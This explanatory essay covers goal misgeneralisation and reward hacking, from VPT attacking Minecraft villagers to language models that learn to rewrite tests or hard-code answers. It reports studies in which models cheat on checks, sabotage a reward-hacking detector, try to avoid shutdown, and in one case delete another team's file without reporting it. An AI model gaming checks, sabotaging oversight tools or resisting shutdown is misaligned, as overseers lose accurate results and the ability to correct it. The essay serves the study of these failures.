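The researchers could also turn the attacks on and off. They recorded the network's activity in front of a tree and in an empty field, then added three times the difference to its activity during play. VPT kept punching the air, even with no trees around. When they subtracted it instead, VPT did not punch a tree right in front of it. Activity associated with trees can therefore drive the attacks, but they did not report whether a villager under leaves produces the same activity.

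More fundamentally, they did not vary the parts of the scene separately. They report no killing rate for a villager held in place without leaves, or for one in different clothes. The scene also contained real wood, so an agent that walked towards it was partly right. Some of the attacks might come from imitation, since Baker and colleagues saw VPT hunt animals and kill zombies before it received any rewards. Comparing brown and differently coloured villagers, with and without leaves overhead, would show whether the combination matters. As with the agents that chose between coloured gems and lines, the answer may depend on how a colour appears in the image the network receives.

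In one attempt to stop VPT from attacking villagers, the researchers let it attack only when its attack probability was at least 99%. In a preliminary test, the agent left the villager alone, chopped a real tree and made a wooden pickaxe, but then got stuck trying to dig through grass. If the threshold is why it spared the villager, the network must respond somewhat differently to a villager than to a trunk. The threshold also blocked attacks the agent needed for digging, apparently because it gave them lower probabilities.

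### A wrong goal or a case of mistaken identity

The behaviour fits Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation, since VPT competently navigates to the villager, aims and keeps punching, but earns no reward for it. In training, attacking brown things under leaves would have yielded wood as reliably as attacking trunks, so the reward did not favour one over the other.

On the other reading, VPT still has the goal of collecting wood but is wrong about where the wood is. Similarly, if a hunter shoots a hiker after mistaking them for a deer, nobody would conclude that the hunter's goal was to shoot hikers.

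The two explanations call for different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model of the world and a learned idea of what is rewarding. If its idea of what is rewarding is wrong, improving its model of the world can make matters worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal. Similarly, a sharper picture would help an agent that mistakes villagers for tree trunks, but it would only help an agent that had learned to attack villagers hit them more accurately.

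The explanation also depends on whether the failure is the wasted time or the villager's death. VPT was rewarded only for items, so punching a villager lost it nothing but time. If the failure is the wasted time, the reward was correct and the question is which of the two readings is right. If the failure is the death, the designers never told the agent to avoid it, and an agent that recognized villagers perfectly might still kill one that stood between it and a tree.

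Researchers could distinguish a wrong goal from mistaken identity by testing whether the network registers the villager as a villager when it attacks. They could train a simple classifier on the network's internal activity to tell villagers from trunks in ordinary scenes, then apply it to the frames just before the first punch. VPT has made a recognition error if the activity looks like that for a trunk, but the goal is at fault if the activity looks like that for a villager and VPT attacks anyway. They would also have to check that the network uses this information. To do so, they could copy the activity produced by a villager in an open field into the staged scene and see whether the attack stops, much as Mini and colleagues swapped the signals for cheese between mazes.

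The definition by Shah and colleagues also requires a second test of whether VPT is capable of the intended task in this scene. They count an agent as capable if it can learn the task quickly compared with learning from scratch. VPT would meet this condition if a little extra training taught it to leave the villager alone and take the logs overhead. Otherwise, the attacks would be a capability failure. Nobody seems to have run either test on VPT.

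The two readings may also describe the same thing. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* interprets the maze experiments by Mini and colleagues as evidence that goal misgeneralisation can result from an internal feature that is imperfectly correlated with the true goal. A trunk detector that also responds to villagers would be such a feature. If VPT has no separate representation of wood as its goal, seeking wood but mistaking villagers for it may be no different from seeking whatever activates the detector.

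For now, the more likely explanation is that VPT mistakes the villagers for trees. This would explain the empty inventory and the blurred boundary, and there is no evidence that VPT targets villagers who don't look like trees. But a comparison with villagers in the open is still missing, and its results could change this conclusion.

### 140 versions of one agent

Jucys and colleagues compared themselves to a biology lab with a single rat. They studied one trained network, and another training run might have produced an agent that left villagers alone. Baker and colleagues also relied on one run per result because training was so expensive, but they argued that this was less of a problem because deep learning results tend to vary little from run to run.

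*MultiSTEVE-1s* tested how much the villager killing varies across 140 versions of the agent. Each version adds a short final training stage that teaches VPT to follow instructions, without repeating VPT's original training, which took days on hundreds of processors. Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues developed this stage in *STEVE-1* (2023) for about $60 of computing, so 140 versions would cost about $8,400 at that price.

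The method picks a later moment in a recording of play and treats what the screen showed then as the goal. VPT learns to predict the actions that led there. A second network translates written instructions into goals of this kind. In a brief earlier trial, Jucys and colleagues told the original STEVE-1 agent to chop trees near a village. It ran to a house and spent several minutes destroying the building.

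All the new versions used the same training settings and differed only in controlled kinds of randomness. Some runs had different random starting values for the newly added weights and different random choices of data. Others differed only in the last binary digit of one starting weight. In the common 32-bit format, flipping that digit changes a weight of 0.01 by about a billionth. Yet the agents that differed only in this digit behaved nearly as differently from one another as the agents with fully different randomness.

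*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar sensitivity in neural networks more generally. Even an extremely small change early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, while the same kind of change had much less effect later. A flipped digit in a starting weight is an early change of this kind, because it is present when training begins.

The 140 agents were similarly capable at ordinary tasks, which supports Baker and colleagues' argument, at least for those tasks. But in one setting, one agent killed villagers less than 5% of the time and another nearly 50% of the time. Training corrects an agent that cannot chop trees, but it can't correct how the agent responds to a villager under leaves if that scene never comes up, so the response can differ from run to run without affecting the training results.

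All 140 agents started from the same copy of VPT, so the differences come only from the final stage of training. Agents trained separately from the beginning might differ even more. The results also limit what researchers can learn from studying the inside of one network. Several parts of VPT's attention mechanism kept their roles in the new versions, but the weight they gave to the same important frame varied considerably.

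### One strange episode

Jucys and colleagues also tried to find out what makes VPT build a crafting table by giving it enough logs for one at the start of the game. The agent ran around briefly, opened its inventory, picked up the logs with the mouse, threw them away and went to find trees to chop. It appeared to be following its usual opening from the beginning, even though this meant discarding the logs it needed.

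This happened on the first try, before the researchers had started recording. When they tried to capture it on video, they ran more than 500 further episodes before seeing it again. In most of the other episodes, VPT used the logs and carried on with its task.

If VPT threw its logs away in 1% of episodes, the chance of it never doing so in 500 episodes would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The true rate is therefore probably below 1%, and the first episode alone would have given a misleading picture of VPT's habits. Seeing something so rare on the first try was a coincidence, but less surprising than it seems, because the researchers put VPT in several unusual situations and would have noticed odd behavior in any of them.

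In a second test, the researchers gave VPT an iron pickaxe and placed it in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore. It chose the tree in the first episode and the ore in the second. Two episodes are too few to establish a preference. At the usual 95% confidence level, these results are compatible with VPT choosing the tree anywhere from about 1% to 99% of the time.

The killing of villagers is much better established, but Jucys and colleagues give its rate without saying how many episodes it is based on. If they saw 6 killings in 20 episodes, the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 54%. With 30 in 100, the range would narrow to between 21% and 40%. Reliably telling a rate of 30% from one of 40% takes about 350 episodes per agent. One episode of VPT takes 15 minutes of processor time, so this would take almost 90 hours for each agent.

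Comparing many agents can also mislead, because the most extreme results are partly luck. Suppose 140 agents all killed villagers at the same rate of 25%, and researchers tested each in 20 episodes. On average, about three agents would score 5% or less and about two would score 50% or more. With 100 episodes each, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce such a wide spread.

Even a precise rate applies only to the conditions of the test. *HarvestBench* (2026) tested whether language models driving a vehicle in a game would swerve to avoid killing animals. Repeating two of the tests six weeks later with identical instructions changed the kill rates by only about one percentage point. But removing four lines about the driving controls from the instructions, none of which mentioned animals, reduced the rate for some models to about a tenth of its original level. VPT's 30% likewise applies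 to a villager that cannot run away, and nobody has measured the rate in an ordinary village.

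## Whether habits learned in games carry over to other settings

Skills learned in games do carry over to other settings, sometimes even to mathematics. Bad habits can carry over too. Language models that learned to cheat at a number puzzle also cheated more at ordinary programming. But nobody seems to have tested whether an aversion, such as the Pokémon agent's avoidance of Pokémon Centers, carries over from one game to another.

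### A Minecraft agent in other worlds

Cai, Mu and colleagues trained an agent called ROCKET-2 on Minecraft alone and then tried it in other 3D environments (*Steering Visuomotor Policy in Open Worlds via Cross-View Goal Alignment*, 2026). A person marks an object in a picture of the scene and chooses an action, such as approaching the object or breaking it. The agent then has to find the object from its own position. It learned by imitating recordings of players whom Baker and colleagues had hired for VPT, and it never received a reward.

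Besides copying the players' actions, the network had to predict where the marked object was in its view and whether it was visible. Adding these two predictions to its training raised its average success rate on three Minecraft tasks from 65% to 94%.

To use the agent elsewhere, the researchers only translated its controls. For example, Minecraft's "attack" became "pick up" in a rescue contest built with the Unreal game engine, where the agent had to find injured people and carry them to stretchers. Without any training in Unreal, it succeeded in 38% of attempts, compared with 26% for the organisers' system, and ranked first of 57 entries. It also managed basic tasks in Doom and in DMLab, a set of 3D mazes.

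Cai and colleagues attribute this partly to a vision network already trained on general images, which they left unchanged. An aversion could carry over the same way. An agent that had learned to turn away from dark passages in Minecraft might do the same in a dark corridor in Unreal if the two looked similar enough. But Cai and colleagues measured only whether the agent completed its tasks, so their results don't show whether it failed 62% of its rescues because it got lost, dropped someone or avoided part of the map.

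ROCKET-2 is also unlikely to have aversions. It never lost points for damage, and a person chooses its target. Its training clips all ended with a player interacting with the target, so they probably showed little of what people do to stay safe, such as waiting in a shelter until morning.

The Minecraft survival agent, which lost 300 points for every death, would be a better subject. Researchers could translate its controls in the same way and let it choose between a lit and an unlit route in a game without monsters. If it took the lit route more often than the version of VPT it started from, its aversion to darkness would have carried over. The test might fail simply because the agent couldn't find its way in another game, since VPT's vision network learned only from Minecraft.

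### Language models that practise on games

Language models start with far broader knowledge than VPT, and several teams have used games to improve their reasoning. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models play against themselves at tic-tac-toe, a tiny version of poker called Kuhn poker, and a negotiation game. The winner earned 1 point and the loser lost 1. Qwen3-4B-Base improved from an average of 34.0% to 44.5% on eight tests of mathematics and other academic reasoning, although it had practised none of those subjects. Training it instead to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the average only to 39.7%.

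Part of the base model's gain may come from learning to write out an answer properly, because it had no training in following instructions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which did have that training, improved by only 2 points. However, the games also helped a model that had already trained on reasoning problems.

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Play to Generalize*, trained a model that can read images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on two games. In Snake, it had to name the best and worst next moves for a snake competing with another for apples. In Rotation, it had to say whether an object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. The table gives its average scores on other tasks:

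| Task | Before | After both games |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with pictures | 47.7 | 50.6 |
| Geometry | 44.8 | 57.1 |
| Arithmetic about scenes made of 3D objects | 54.9 | 81.7 |
| College-level questions in many subjects | 45.7 | 47.7 |
| General vision | 72.4 | 72.2 |

The improvement depended on rewarding good moves. When the researchers rewarded random moves in Snake instead, the model barely improved. Hints in the game's instructions, such as calculating the distance to the nearest apple, also contributed. Training on Snake raised the mathematics score by 1.7 points with such hints and by only 0.3 without them. Even without the hints, the geometry score rose by about 5 points.

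The model also nearly doubled its total score on seven Atari games it had not trained on, from 1,253 to 2,251. This is weak evidence of broad transfer, because 70% of the increase came from Ms. Pac-Man, which awards points in large numbers. The model's score in Pong did not change, and its score in Breakout fell from 9 to 0.

Both teams found side effects on the models' abilities. Xie and colleagues found that general vision scores hardly changed on average, though the score on one document-reading test fell from 95.7 to 92.7. When they trained the model to imitate good Snake moves instead of training it with rewards, its mathematics score fell by almost 10 points and its geometry score by almost 13.

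Liu and colleagues found a habit that did hurt performance outside the games. In early versions, the models gradually stopped reasoning after about 200 rounds of training and left the space for their thoughts empty. The team prevented this by comparing each result with the model's average in the same game and role, so that the model got no credit merely for moving first. If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.4 points and the second averages −0.4, a 1-point win counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second.

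Academic tests can show that a model has lost skills, but not that it has gained new inclinations. For example, good play in Kuhn poker includes bluffing, and a model that had become more willing to mislead people could still do well in mathematics. To detect that change, researchers would have to compare how often the model misleads people before and after it trains on the games.

### From a number puzzle to programming

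The best evidence that an unwanted habit can carry over from a game to other settings comes from a puzzle in which the player combines several numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 3, 5 and 8 can reach 43 with 5 × 8 + 3. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) had language models write the answer in one file, while a second file held the test that checked it. The models could edit both files and earned a reward whenever the test passed, so they could cheat by changing the target to 16, which is 3 + 5 + 8, or by rewriting the test so that it always passed. The researchers separately checked whether the models had really solved the puzzle and did not use the results in training.

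Only two of eight models learned to cheat from the rewards alone. The team then added a stage before the reward training, in which the models imitated solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it could not find an answer. The team kept every solution that passed the test, as developers commonly do, so about 190 of the 15,599 examples were cheats.

After imitating these examples, the models still hardly ever cheated, but the rewards then produced the habit in several that had not developed it before. Qwen2.5-7B was cheating on 96% of puzzles by the end of training. When the researchers removed the cheats from the examples and repeated the training, it almost never cheated and solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly.

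Khalifa and colleagues next gave three of the trained models programming problems from HumanEval, a standard benchmark. Each problem had up to three visible tests and further hidden ones. Another language model judged whether a solution was a cheat, for example because it contained the answers to the visible tests instead of a general method. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of cheats rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 4% to 41% for a related model specialised in programming. For a third model, Qwen3-8B, the share was 3% after the imitation stage and 17% after the rewards.

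These percentages leave out solutions that fail the visible tests, so they can rise even if a model cheats no more often than before. If a model produces 72 honest passes and 3 cheats, its rate is 4%. If it then got worse at programming and produced only 20 honest passes, the same 3 cheats would make the rate 13%. But honest passes would have to fall to about 4 for the rate to reach 41%, so a loss of skill is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

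A further experiment supports the idea that rewards for cheating were responsible. The researchers deducted a penalty p whenever Qwen2.5-7B cheated at the puzzle, so that a cheat earned 1 − p points, an honest solution 1 and a failure 0. If the model solves a share q of puzzles honestly, honesty pays better when

q > 1 − p

The model has to solve more than 75% of puzzles before honesty is worthwhile if the penalty is 0.25, but only 25% if the penalty is 0.75. As the penalty rose, cheating on HumanEval, where the penalty never applied, fell from 38% to 15%, which is still five times the rate before training.

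The habit took a different form in the new setting. In the puzzle, Qwen2.5-7B nearly always rewrote the test, while the typical cheat on HumanEval was to copy expected answers into the program. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit rewards rather than one particular trick. However, the two settings are similar, since both involve writing code that has to pass a test. It is still unknown whether the habit would carry over to tasks without code.

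### From cheating to sabotage

Two studies from 2025 suggest that learning to cheat can also lead to worse behaviour. For *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues collected more than a thousand examples of cheating on small, harmless tasks such as writing a poem or a simple function. In a typical example, the answer satisfies the stated grading method but not the user's purpose. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 and three other models to imitate these examples. The models then cheated in new settings and preferred graders who knew less. GPT-4.1 also behaved badly in ways unrelated to cheating, such as fantasising about ruling as a dictator and trying to avoid being shut down.

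That training used imitation rather than rewards. Khalifa and colleagues point out that most of the examples were cheats by design. A developer's real training data would contain far fewer cheats.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic used more realistic conditions in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it with rewards on programming tasks that the company had used for its own products. The model learned to cheat and became misaligned in other ways at about the same time. When asked to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the tool in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved as an agent. In Anthropic research from August 2026, cheating in training again led to more serious misbehaviour, according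 to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

One result in the 2025 Anthropic study limits how far its findings apply to game agents. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the other misbehaviour mostly disappeared. The actions and rewards were much the same, so the spread to other misbehaviour seems to have depended on what the model associated with cheating. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about people who cheat and what else they do. The agent that drove the CoastRunners boat had no such associations, so there is no reason to expect its habit of circling to lead to sabotage.

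Language models can also pick up cheating from one another without further training. Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models for *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat that passed as acceptable work, 70% cheated on a new problem where no teammates' work was visible, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work. The agents' networks did not change, so the habit must have come from what they had just read. A game agent like Whidden's, which starts each game with no record of the last, could not pass on a habit this way.

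### How often current models cheat

The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave on safety tests, in early December 2026. The tracker's reward-hacking test compares 20 models in 25 scenarios based on ordinary work, not games. The figures below are the share of runs in which a model cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The figures for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA.

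| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The test uses a broad definition of cheating. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. The agent may have been careless about a boundary rather than exploiting a flaw in a score. According to Faisal, each variant of a scenario ran five times, so a gap as small as the one between 0.8% and 1.1% means little, but the gap between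 0.8% and 62.8% is large enough to matter.

These rates show how the models behave now, but not where the behaviour came from. Tracing it to games would require comparing two copies of a model that differ only in whether they were trained on games, and the companies have not published such a comparison.

Other tests also point to training as the source of the differences. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its tests of what models can do. According to CyberScoop in July 2026, more capable models were not more likely to cheat, and the researchers suspected that developers' training and alignment methods explained the differences.

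### Does varied training remove proxies?

If one agent trains in hundreds of games and other environments, the habits from each might cancel out or build up. *AI Goals Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, gives reasons to expect some of them to last. Training strengthens whatever tendencies led to reward, whether the agent treats them as means or as ends. A tendency that helps in only one environment, such as running to the right, will lose reward in the others and fade. Gathering resources, acquiring information and gaining influence help almost everywhere, so training could keep strengthening them until the agent pursues them for their own sake. The forecast describes this as one of several possibilities, another being that the agent adopts the goals its developers wrote down.

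The argument holds even if such a proxy does not help in every environment, because training does little to correct a habit that rarely loses much reward, such as heading for the red room when the treasure is nearly always there.

The opposing argument is that varied training teaches an agent to distinguish goals from proxies. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a small share of levels made failures much rarer, and methods that seek out the levels where an agent does worst can make even rarer examples effective. ROCKET-2 goes further because people mark different objects for it to interact with, so no single object or place can stand in for the goal. Broad pretraining should also help. The CoinRun agent had to learn what mattered from pixels and points, while a language model can already distinguish a coin from a wall, and its developers can tell it which one they want.

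The number puzzle results partly support this view. Six of the eight models that trained on rewards alone got better at the real task, even though cheating would have earned full marks. But about 190 bad examples were enough to undo this in several of them. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted a set of small grid games, built in 2017 to test the safety of game agents, for language models. The pretrained models still exploited flawed rewards in these simple games, which the paper attributes to capable models pursuing proxies, not to particular training choices.

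Both arguments can be right, because they apply to different proxies. Varied training can separate the goal from anything that varies independently of it, such as the position of a coin, but not from something that accompanies reward in every environment. The clearest example is passing an automatic check. If every environment rewards passing a check, an agent that aims to satisfy the check gets the same reward as one that aims to do the task wherever the check is sound, and more wherever it is not, so adding more environments of the same kind would not separate the two aims.

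None of this evidence directly tests the forecast's main prediction. To do that, researchers would need to train some agents on a few games and others on many, all with collecting things usually rewarded, and then put them in a new game where it isn't. The results would support the forecast if agents trained on more games kept collecting for longer, even after thousands of episodes without reward for it. Stopping sooner would favour the opposing view.

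### Byrnes's trade-off

More training on rewards can reduce one problem and worsen another. In *Perils of Under- vs Over-Sculpting AGI Desires* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considers a future AI whose desires keep changing in response to rewards. If the rewards shape its desires too little, it may generalise wrongly from the few situations it has met, as the CoinRun agent did. With more shaping, its desires fit the reward function more closely, including any mistakes in it, and the AI learns to exploit those mistakes.

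The number puzzle illustrates the second half of this. Suppose a model solves 60% of puzzles honestly, while rewriting the test always works. Honest play earns an average of 0.6 points per puzzle and cheating earns 1, so further training favours cheating once the model has found it. Stopping early would avoid this, but the developers would have to know when to stop, and the score they can see goes up whether the model is learning arithmetic or learning to cheat. Byrnes also thinks that halting all such learning after a set time is too crude, and that blocking only certain changes would cause its own problems, since the result would depend on the order in which the AI learned things.

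Byrnes's argument concerns a kind of AI that nobody has built, and the trade-off may be less severe for some rewards than for others. If a reward has no exploitable error, more training only helps. If a reward is harder to cheat, a model can train for longer before it learns to do so. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) tested this on the same number puzzle by adding a second reward, which a program learned from demonstrations of how to solve the puzzle. A model trained only on the flawed test soon stopped doing the arithmetic and edited the test instead. With the added reward, the model cheated very little and solved almost as many puzzles as one trained on the correct reward, even though 10% of the demonstrations were cheats. The method needs mostly honest demonstrations, which in a racing game would be recordings of people finishing the race.
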